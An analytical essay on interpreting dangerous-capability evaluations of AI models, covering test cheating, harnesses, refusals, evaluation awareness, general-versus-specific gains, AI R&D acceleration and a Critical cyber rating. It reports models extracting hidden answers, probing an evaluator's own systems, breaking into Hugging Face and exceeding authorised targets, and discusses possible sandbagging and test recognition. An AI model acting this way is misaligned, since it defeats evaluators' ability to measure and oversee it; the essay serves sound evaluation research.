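The trend is weak evidence here, because its prediction would be the same whether or not Sol had departed from it. The benchmark scores measure Sol itself, but the developer supplied them. Together they are probably enough to make a huge leap unlikely, which is sufficient for the judgement, but they can't be used to distinguish a horizon of 11 hours from one of 30. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

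### Is cheating a capability worth measuring?

One objection to METR's standard method is that it gives no credit for a real skill. Extracting hidden source code is difficult, and a criminal who uses a model to attack a company won't care whether the model follows the rules. If the aim is to measure how dangerous a model is, perhaps successes achieved by cheating should count.

I think the answer depends on whether the shortcut would exist outside the test.

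CAISI gives an example from its internal version of CVE-Bench, where GPT-4o had to crash a server by exploiting a specific flaw. It sent the server endless random data instead, and the grader accepted the crash. A real attacker could do the same, so the run is evidence that the model can disrupt a badly protected server, but not that it can exploit the flaw, which is what the test was for. Sol's extraction of expected answers has even less bearing on long software projects, which usually have no hidden answer to extract.

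Behaviour in a faulty test may still be good evidence of a different hazard. During one AISI cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The run is useless as a measure of the intended hacking skill, but it is better evidence that a model will act outside its permitted scope than most tests designed for that purpose.

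Counting successful cheating toward a capability score would mix a model's capability with its tendency to cheat. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks that training methods have a large influence on cheating. The score could therefore fall because a new model cheated less, even if its skills had grown.

OpenAI has since tested the behaviour separately, using an evaluation informed by the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when a task was difficult or impossible, compared with 0% for Astra. This is the developer's own test, based on an incident it already knew about, so the 0% may not carry over to other situations.

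It makes sense to mark cheating runs as failures on the original test and to pass their transcripts to whoever investigates unsanctioned behaviour. The evaluator can then close the loophole and repeat the task to see whether the model can solve it without cheating. Clearer instructions also help. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt did not require models to use the specified flaw, but CAISI now warns them in a new prompt that any other method will count as a failure.

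### Harness differences

A harness can change a score as much as a new model does. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, offers an unusually clean comparison, though it doesn't test for a hazard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so earlier work isn't lost. The two headline scores used different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap, since at the maximum setting Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

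OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 despite having completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. The harness was deleting the model's reasoning after every move and dropping its oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that fixing both raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

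TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points, although the two models ran in different harnesses. When both use the Standard harness, the gap is still 55 points. In a dangerous-capability test, the other 37 points, which come from the change of harness, could look like a sudden advance in a hazardous capability.

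The right harness depends on the evaluator's question. An evaluator checking whether a model has departed from a trend should use the same harness as for its predecessors. Checking whether the model could reach a dangerous level requires the strongest harness the evaluator can build, because a malicious user could build one too. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that a pass rate alone cannot show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

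### Refusals counted as inability

Dubois and colleagues ran 40 hacking challenges ten times each and got unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the failed attempts, they found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped partway through. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many ways. Mohl and colleagues cite an AISI review in which a model refused about 30% of tasks through the tool meant for submitting answers.

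Refusal-corrected scoring leaves refusals out of the calculation, as in the virology example. If a model answers *c* of *n* questions correctly and refuses *r*, its raw score is *c*/*n* and its corrected score is *c*/(*n* − *r*). The correction works well if the refused questions are typical of the test, but a model is more likely to refuse the dangerous ones, which may also be the hardest.

In an invented test of 100 questions, 60 cover background biology and 40 cover hazardous detail:

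| | Questions | Refused | Answered | Correct | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 60 | 0 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 80% |
| Hazardous detail | 40 | 30 | 10 | 4 | 10% | 40% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 | 52 | 52% | 74% |

The raw score of 52% counts every refusal as not knowing the answer. The corrected score of 74% is too high because most of the answers it counts are to easier questions. Correcting each type of question separately gives 80% of 60 plus 40% of 40, or 64 correct answers out of 100. If the alarm level were 60%, the two corrected scores would trigger the alarm, but the raw score would not.

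Even the 64% depends heavily on ten answers. If two more of them had been correct, it would rise to 72%. Without any assumption about the refused questions, the evaluator knows only that the model would score between 52% and 82%. It is better to give all 100 questions to a version of the model without its refusals or blocking filters (a safeguards-off variant), as long as removing them hasn't changed what the model knows.

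*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. In the paper's trial on older models, OpenAI's o1 had extensive dangerous knowledge but a strong tendency to refuse. The result with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get from such a model, but not what someone could get after stealing it and training the refusals away.

### Models that recognise the test

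A model that detects it is being tested may not behave as it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes errors in both directions. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has inferred that actions in a simulation have no consequences. It could also deliberately underperform, which is much harder to detect.

Recognizing a test can also lower a model's score by making it refuse to answer. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found more refusals in responses where models mentioned being tested, whether they thought the test was about capability or safety. This is only a correlation, and a dangerous-looking question might prompt both the suspicion and the refusal. But it gives evaluators another reason to check for refusals when a model's reasoning mentions a test.

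Evaluators can sometimes easily remove the clues that tell a model it is being tested, then run the test again. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". If the model's behaviour changes once such a clue is removed, recognising the test probably affected the first result. If it doesn't change, the model may have been unaffected, or it may have recognised the test from something else.

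Noticing a test is also different from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

The number of times a model mentions a test is especially hard to interpret. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Sol mentioned tests far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* gives two opposite explanations, that Sol may be worse at recognising tests or that it may recognise them without mentioning it. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation, which makes the first, more comforting explanation harder to accept.

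## Separating a specific hazard from general improvement

If a flag passes these checks, the model has probably become better at something. Evaluators then have to work out whether it has improved at the hazardous capability in particular or at most things. This is difficult because scores on tests of dangerous knowledge usually rise with scores on ordinary tests.

### Why hazard scores rise with general ability

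*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how close the connection is, using the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. The models are long out of date, but later researchers have used much the same method. The paper applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If *B* is the table of standardised scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and *w* is the list of weights, then the entries of *Bw* are the models' general capability scores. This one number per model captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests.

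The researchers compared models' general capability with their results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions about knowledge that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The rank correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (They reported these as negative numbers because they scored hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety.) For comparison, they cited a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing.

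Hazard scores rise with general capability for at least two reasons. Hazard questions need the same skills as other hard questions, such as recalling science and reasoning in steps. Training a larger model on more data also improves all these skills at once. In Ren and colleagues' results, training compute predicted hazard scores about as well as general capability did.

The correlation may be weaker among today's leading models, which are closer together in ability. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, warns that correlations are inflated when the models tested span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. An evaluator who compares a new model with its immediate predecessor shouldn't assume that a correlation like 0.875 still applies.

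General ability also makes multiple flags harder to interpret. If biology and cyber scores had only general ability in common, they would still correlate at roughly 0.875 × 0.860, or 0.75. High scores in both, like the simultaneous warnings for Gemini 4 Argon, are therefore weak evidence of two separate hazards.

General ability is a much better guide to what a model knows than to whether it will refuse. Ren and colleagues also tested how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Correlations between resistance and general capability ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models tended to resist less, but not reliably. Evaluators should therefore use safeguards-off variants when they compare hazard scores with general ability.

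### What a general index measures

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they began testing traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. Social scientists call such a trait a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to language models' capabilities.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several ways to check whether a test measures its construct. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on similar tests, and discriminant validity if they don't agree with scores on tests of different things.

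A virology test can meet the first two standards and fail the third. Its questions may cover the right material, and its scores may correlate with those of other virology tests. But if its scores correlate nearly as well with results in mathematics, a rise in them is poor evidence that the model has improved at virology in particular. Ren and colleagues warn of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of believing that two things differ because they have different names.

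Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines a larger and more varied collection of tests. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When it applied principal component analysis to the underlying data, the first component captured about half of the variation, the second was borderline significant, and the others were no larger than noise would produce. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so knowing a benchmark's subject adds surprisingly little information.

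Models scored highly on the second component if they did well at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Many cyber tests are also agent tasks, so a Claude model might exceed its predicted score on one because Anthropic concentrates on agentic coding, not because of anything specific to hacking. Evaluators can allow for this by checking whether the same developer's earlier models also exceeded their predictions.

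It is less clear why a single dimension explains so much. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities. Such correlations would appear in both worlds.

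A jump in virology alone would be surprising in a deep world, so an evaluator should first suspect leaked answers or chance. In a contingent world, a developer could easily cause such a jump by training a model on specialised biology data. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, and considers developers' heavy investment in specialised training data somewhat better evidence. If the contingent view is right, evaluators should check what a model was trained on before they interpret its scores.

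### Predicting the hazard score

Evaluators can use a general index to estimate how much of a rise general improvement explains. They plot earlier models' hazard scores (*H*) against the index (*G*) and fit a line, *H* = *a* + *bG*. The slope *b* is the number of points that the hazard score gains for each point on the index. For a new model, the residual is the part of the rise that the line does not predict:

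residual = Δ*H* − *b*Δ*G*

Δ is the change since the previous model. To judge how surprising the residual is, evaluators divide it by the residual standard deviation, the typical size of such errors among earlier models.

In a hypothetical case, the index rises 10 points and the slope is 2, so the line predicts a 20-point rise in the hazard score. The score actually rises 26 points. The residual standard deviation is 4, so the unexplained 6 points equal 1.5 standard deviations.

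A residual of 6 points is weak evidence of a specific jump. If residuals follow a normal distribution, one at least this large will occur by chance about 7% of the time on any one test. Suppose evaluators initially put the chance of a specific jump at 10% and expected such a jump to add about 8 points. A residual of 6 is 2.7 times as likely with the jump as without it, so the probability rises only to 23%.

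Even 1.5 standard deviations may be an overestimate, because the calculation takes the line for granted:

| Assumption | Predicted rise | Unexplained rise | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope is exactly 2, and rises usually miss the line by 4 points | 20 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Slope has a standard error of 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 1.2 |
| The 4 points describe single scores, so a difference between two scores varies by 5.7 | 20 | 6 | 1.1 |
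| The true relationship is an S-shaped curve | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves to its benchmarks, so scores rise slowly near 0% and 100% and fastest in between. On one such curve, a gain of 10 points on Epoch's capability index raises a model's score from 17% to 37%, and the next 10 raise it from 37% to 63%. An evaluator who had seen only the first rise would expect another 20 percentage points and might attribute the extra 6 to a specific hazard, even though the curve predicts them from general improvement.

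The index also has no natural scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares its intervals to those of IQ, which depend on modelling assumptions. Ten points among weak models may not represent the same improvement as ten among strong ones, so the slope can change because of the scale alone.

Evaluators also have to choose which tests go into the index. Ren and colleagues included medical exam questions in theirs. If a developer trained a model heavily on biology, those scores might rise along with the hazard score, and evaluators would count part of a specific gain as general improvement. They could easily leave medicine out, but leaving programming out of an index for cyber tests would make ordinary gains in programming look like gains in hacking.

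More tests of the same hazard help if their errors are independent. If four such tests each exceeded the prediction by 6 points, their average would be 3 standard deviations above it. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1.9 standard deviations above. Some correlation is likely, since chrisg777 notes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the errors in Epoch's predictions of benchmark scores follow patterns. Tests of one hazard can also disagree, as GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores did.

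### Matched control tasks

A matched control task needs the same skills as a hazard test but has no harmful content. If a model gains 15 points on the hazard test and 14 on the control, little of the gain is specific to the hazard. The harmless biology questions in the earlier virology example were a loose control because they shared only a broad subject with the hazard test. A closer control would also match its format, length and number of reasoning steps.

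Ren and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, though not for a hazard. AdvGLUE tests robustness by adding typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to questions from GLUE, a standard language test. AdvGLUE scores correlated with general capability at 0.655, compared with 0.617 for the corresponding parts of GLUE. The altered questions depended on general ability about as much as the originals did, so the researchers had little reason to treat AdvGLUE as a separate measure of robustness.

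For dangerous capabilities, the closeness of the match depends on the hazard. These pairs are illustrations:

| Hazard test | Possible control | What the control cannot match |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting laboratory work with a dangerous virus | The same kind of work with a harmless virus | Knowledge particular to the dangerous virus, and the model's willingness to discuss it |
| Exploiting a flaw in a program | Finding and repairing the same flaw | The further steps that turn a flaw into a working attack |
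| Speeding up AI research | Speeding up research in another computational science | Very little, because the skills are nearly the same |

It is also hard to match the control questions to the hazard questions in difficulty. If the control questions are easier, strong models will score close to 100% on them, and any further progress will appear only on the hazard test. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing pairs of hazard and control questions that several earlier models answered about equally well.

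In cybersecurity, a control task can be too similar to the attack test it is compared with, because finding a flaw in order to repair it is also much of an attacker's work. If scores on the control and the attack test rise equally, the evaluator can conclude that the improvement wasn't specific to attacks, but not that the model is safe.

### When general improvement is enough

A residual is evidence about why a score rose, not about how dangerous the model is. Suppose that in the invented case the old model scored 37% and the developer had set its alarm at 55%. The 20 points predicted from general improvement would take the new model to 57%, past the alarm, without any specific jump. Specialised training might instead raise a small model from 5% to 25%, which would leave a large residual, but the model might still be too weak to help anyone.

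The cause of a gain affects what the developer can do about it. If the gain came from specialised data, the developer can leave that data out of the next model or try to make the current one unlearn it. Ren and colleagues describe WMDP as a way to measure how well unlearning and similar methods work. General improvement is much harder to remove because the same skills make the model useful, so the developer has to rely more on safeguards.

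### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is the hazard closest to general ability. An evaluator can't subtract general improvement from the result, because faster general improvement is what the hazard would produce.

Anthropic assesses how AI affects the pace of its own research. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it concluded that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. It also found that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which in practice means doubling the company's overall rate of progress. To apply this threshold, the company has to establish how much faster progress has become and how much of the increase is due to AI.

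Anthropic measures progress with AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. Between August and October 2026, it let METR examine internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interview roughly 15 employees. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

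METR's main estimate, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

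METR's estimate of acceleration depends on the choice of data and the method of analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Including unreleased models raised the estimate, which, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), explains why it was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. An evaluator with access only to public models might see much less acceleration.

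Infobae also reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily verified tasks, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, the ratio is 1.9, but if the more typical rate was 12 points a year, the ratio is only about 1.6.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. New research ideas or better data could also explain the acceleration, so the 80% estimate depends on further evidence, much of which outsiders can't see.

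The evidence they can see is indirect. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI lets staff do half the work on a project 12 times as fast, but the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before, the project goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85, times as fast.

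In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys. It pointed out that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

The volume of code is less subjective. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions and conclusion. Even if the calculation is right, doubling researchers' output need not double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power.

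### Do Anthropic and METR agree?

In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

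In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

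The dispute resumed in November with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks before METR's assessment. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi reports 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). Anthropic still concluded that internal use of the model did not double its aggregate research progress. thezvi objects that 32 of 100 refits of the estimate came out at 2 or more, so the company couldn't confidently exclude a doubling. Based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

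The various figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Is it limited to AI's effect? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Employees' own estimates of their productivity | Yes, but for individuals |
| More than 2 | Researchers' output, as calculated by Kwa | Yes, but only from coding agents |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) and 1.88 (Mythos 5.2 system card) | Growth in AECI compared with its earlier rate | No |
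| About 1.7 | The 1.9 with only 80% of the increase counted | Yes, if the 80% is right |

METR and Anthropic therefore agree almost exactly about the overall pace. But the threshold applies to acceleration due to AI. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, then AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. For AI alone to raise it to 2, the total would have to be 2.25, which is near the top of Anthropic's interval. In that case, far fewer than 32 of the 100 refits would cross the threshold, and Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable as a best estimate.

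It is harder to defend as a confident conclusion. The 80% is tentative, METR's interval extends to 2.8, and a comparison with the period before October 2025 leaves out any help AI was already giving then. Anthropic is also least willing to publish the evidence that would narrow these uncertainties. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

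Another problem is that Anthropic applies the threshold to each model, while the acceleration is company-wide. METR's figure of 1.9 includes data from an internal model, Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. METR tested a version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and thought it unlikely that this version could fully automate the company's research. Neither that judgment nor the 1.9 figure isolates Mythos 5.2's contribution to the acceleration.

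Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold applies if the company either observes a doubling or expects one. The Mythos 5.2 system card describes recent progress as a change of slope, not a one-time jump. A steeper slope would put each new model further ahead of the old trend, whereas progress could return to its old pace after a jump. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to thezvi, the company acknowledged there that it had met the threshold based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

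## Confirming a cyber hazard

METR and Anthropic can't settle their dispute by experiment, because nobody can rerun a year of Anthropic's research without AI. But cyber evaluators can test whether a model can break into a well-protected program by giving it a copy and seeing whether it gets in. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra. It used roughly this method to conclude on 1 September that Astra had one.

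### What Critical means

Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- *Exploit condition*: without human intervention, the model can identify and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems.
- *Attack condition*: given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out novel end-to-end strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets.

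An exploit uses a security flaw to make software do something its owner would not allow. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so they have no fix ready. Hardened systems have extra protections that make flaws harder to exploit.

A model could meet the exploit condition and still be poor at carrying out attacks, for instance if it could exploit a browser but couldn't navigate a company's network. When OpenAI explained what the classification meant for Astra, it described only the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, and most of the evidence it has published is about that ability.

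On 7 August OpenAI had a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments. It had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, so a large improvement on Sol was enough to make it uncertain whether Astra had reached Critical. Confirming a Critical rating required rule-in tests, and the old tests were no use for this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company retired two test sets it had used to assess the High level because models had saturated them.

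### From a perfect score to a working exploit

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed program, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and tries to turn the flaw into an attack. A grader checks for 16 milestones, the last of which is running code of the attacker's choice. The score for each flaw is the share of milestones that the model reaches across five attempts, and reaching the last one in any attempt earns the full score.

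Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, but it may not have succeeded on every attempt. A model that succeeded in 60% of its attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success in five on a given flaw, and about a two-in-three chance of at least one success on all 41 flaws.

The bigger problem was that the flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control. OpenAI concluded that contamination may have inflated the results.

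It therefore built a replacement set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran code of its choice much more often than Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. Memory of these flaws can't explain that gap. The set covers only V8. With 20 flaws, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the set is better for showing that a large gap exists than for measuring its size.

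In the most informative result of this test, which OpenAI hadn't planned, Astra found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These exploits are doubtful as answers to the assigned tasks, much like the successes by cheating in other evaluations. But they are better evidence for the exploit condition than anything the benchmark was designed to collect, because nobody had published an answer for Astra to remember.

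OpenAI's experts then tested for zero-days directly. They gave Astra a widely used browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system, along with source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work.

After 29 hours, Astra had a browser exploit that ran code outside the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. If they had not checked, a fault in the test would have become part of the evidence for a Critical classification. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within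 12 hours. OpenAI's announcement describes a chain of several flaws in the operating system attack and its system card describes one, but either would count.

### Why a working exploit is strong evidence

Software can check whether an exploit works. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 challenges, the target machine holds a freshly generated secret, and a model succeeds only if it retrieves the secret by running code there. The model can't guess the secret, and no grader has to judge how dangerous a piece of writing sounds. Evaluators can run these tests on isolated copies without attacking anyone, provided the isolation holds. The isolation failed in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a run of this benchmark.

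A zero-day exploit also rules out most of the harmless explanations for a flag. Leaked answers can't explain the exploit, and a scoring error is unlikely if the experts can run it themselves. General improvement may well be the cause, but that would not change the verdict.

Establishing which flaw the model used is harder. ExploitBench gave Astra credit for an attack through a flaw other than the intended one. OpenAI also found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, and added an AI agent to audit each solution. ExploitGym uses an AI judge for the same purpose. If these judges make mistakes, the scores for the intended tasks will be wrong, but the mistakes don't change whether an exploit works.

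### What Irregular found

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the results of tests that the security company ran with OpenAI. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench tests multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges test single skills.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
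| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra is a large advance over Sol.

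Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI reports two. In its browser test, for example, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so Astra's exploit alone would not have compromised an ordinary installation. OpenAI's experts saw Astra escape the sandbox as well.

Both accounts could be right. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total, with web access, while Irregular tested without the public internet. There were also only seven Elite challenges, and a model with a 35% chance of solving each would fail all seven about one time in twenty. The difficulty labels may also be unreliable, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

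The disagreement matters most for the word "many" in the exploit condition. OpenAI describes "several" long evaluations by its experts but gives results for only two targets, so the success rate is unclear. Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 targets inspired by software in OpenAI's own systems, provides some further support. All but one of its flaws were zero-days, and Astra broke 10 of the targets while Sol broke one, but OpenAI says it does not rely on this software as its main protection. The evidence is very strong that Astra can exploit unknown flaws in some hardened systems, but the claim that it can do so in many is a reasonable extrapolation from rather few cases.

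### AISI's cyber ranges

A working exploit is only one part of an attack. AISI uses its cyber ranges to test whether models can complete the rest. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
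|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in a later report | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the higher one comes from AISI's later account.

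With only ten attempts, a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 would appear more than a third of the time even if the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones. Cooling Tower is better evidence of an improvement, because no model had completed it before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of the public argument about Mythos Preview to this difference between versions, because some people who thought it no better than GPT-5.5 were looking at tests of an early checkpoint.

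Failures on a range are hard to attribute. The earlier Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections of Cooling Tower, so evaluators can infer very little from its failure about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly says that models that stall partway through an attack may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may be unable to keep a long plan going.

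Successes have a different limitation because the ranges have no defensive software and no staff watching for intruders. The attacker also starts inside the network, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended organisation.

If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and shut the attacker out, only 19% of attacks would get through undetected, and a completion rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. A careful model might be detected less often by avoiding noisy actions, but Irregular's results give some reason to doubt this, because evasion was the one skill in which Astra was hardly better than Sol. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges.

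As of late November 2026, AISI had listed a post on Astra's unsanctioned actions but no range results for Astra. The nearest evidence on whether Astra meets the attack condition is therefore its CyScenarioBench result, in which it completed nine of ten scenarios at least once. That result is impressive, but OpenAI's verdict has stronger evidence on the exploit condition, and the verdict requires only one of the two conditions.

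### General skill or cyber training?

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra further trained to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI rated this model Critical too, up from High for the previous specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Comparing these models roughly shows how much the specialised training contributed. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives ExploitGym scores of 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, 42.4% for Astra and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. Astra, the new general model, scored about 10 points higher than the old specialist, and specialised training added about 6 more. If the runs are comparable, OpenAI would have created most of this hazard even without building a cyber model.

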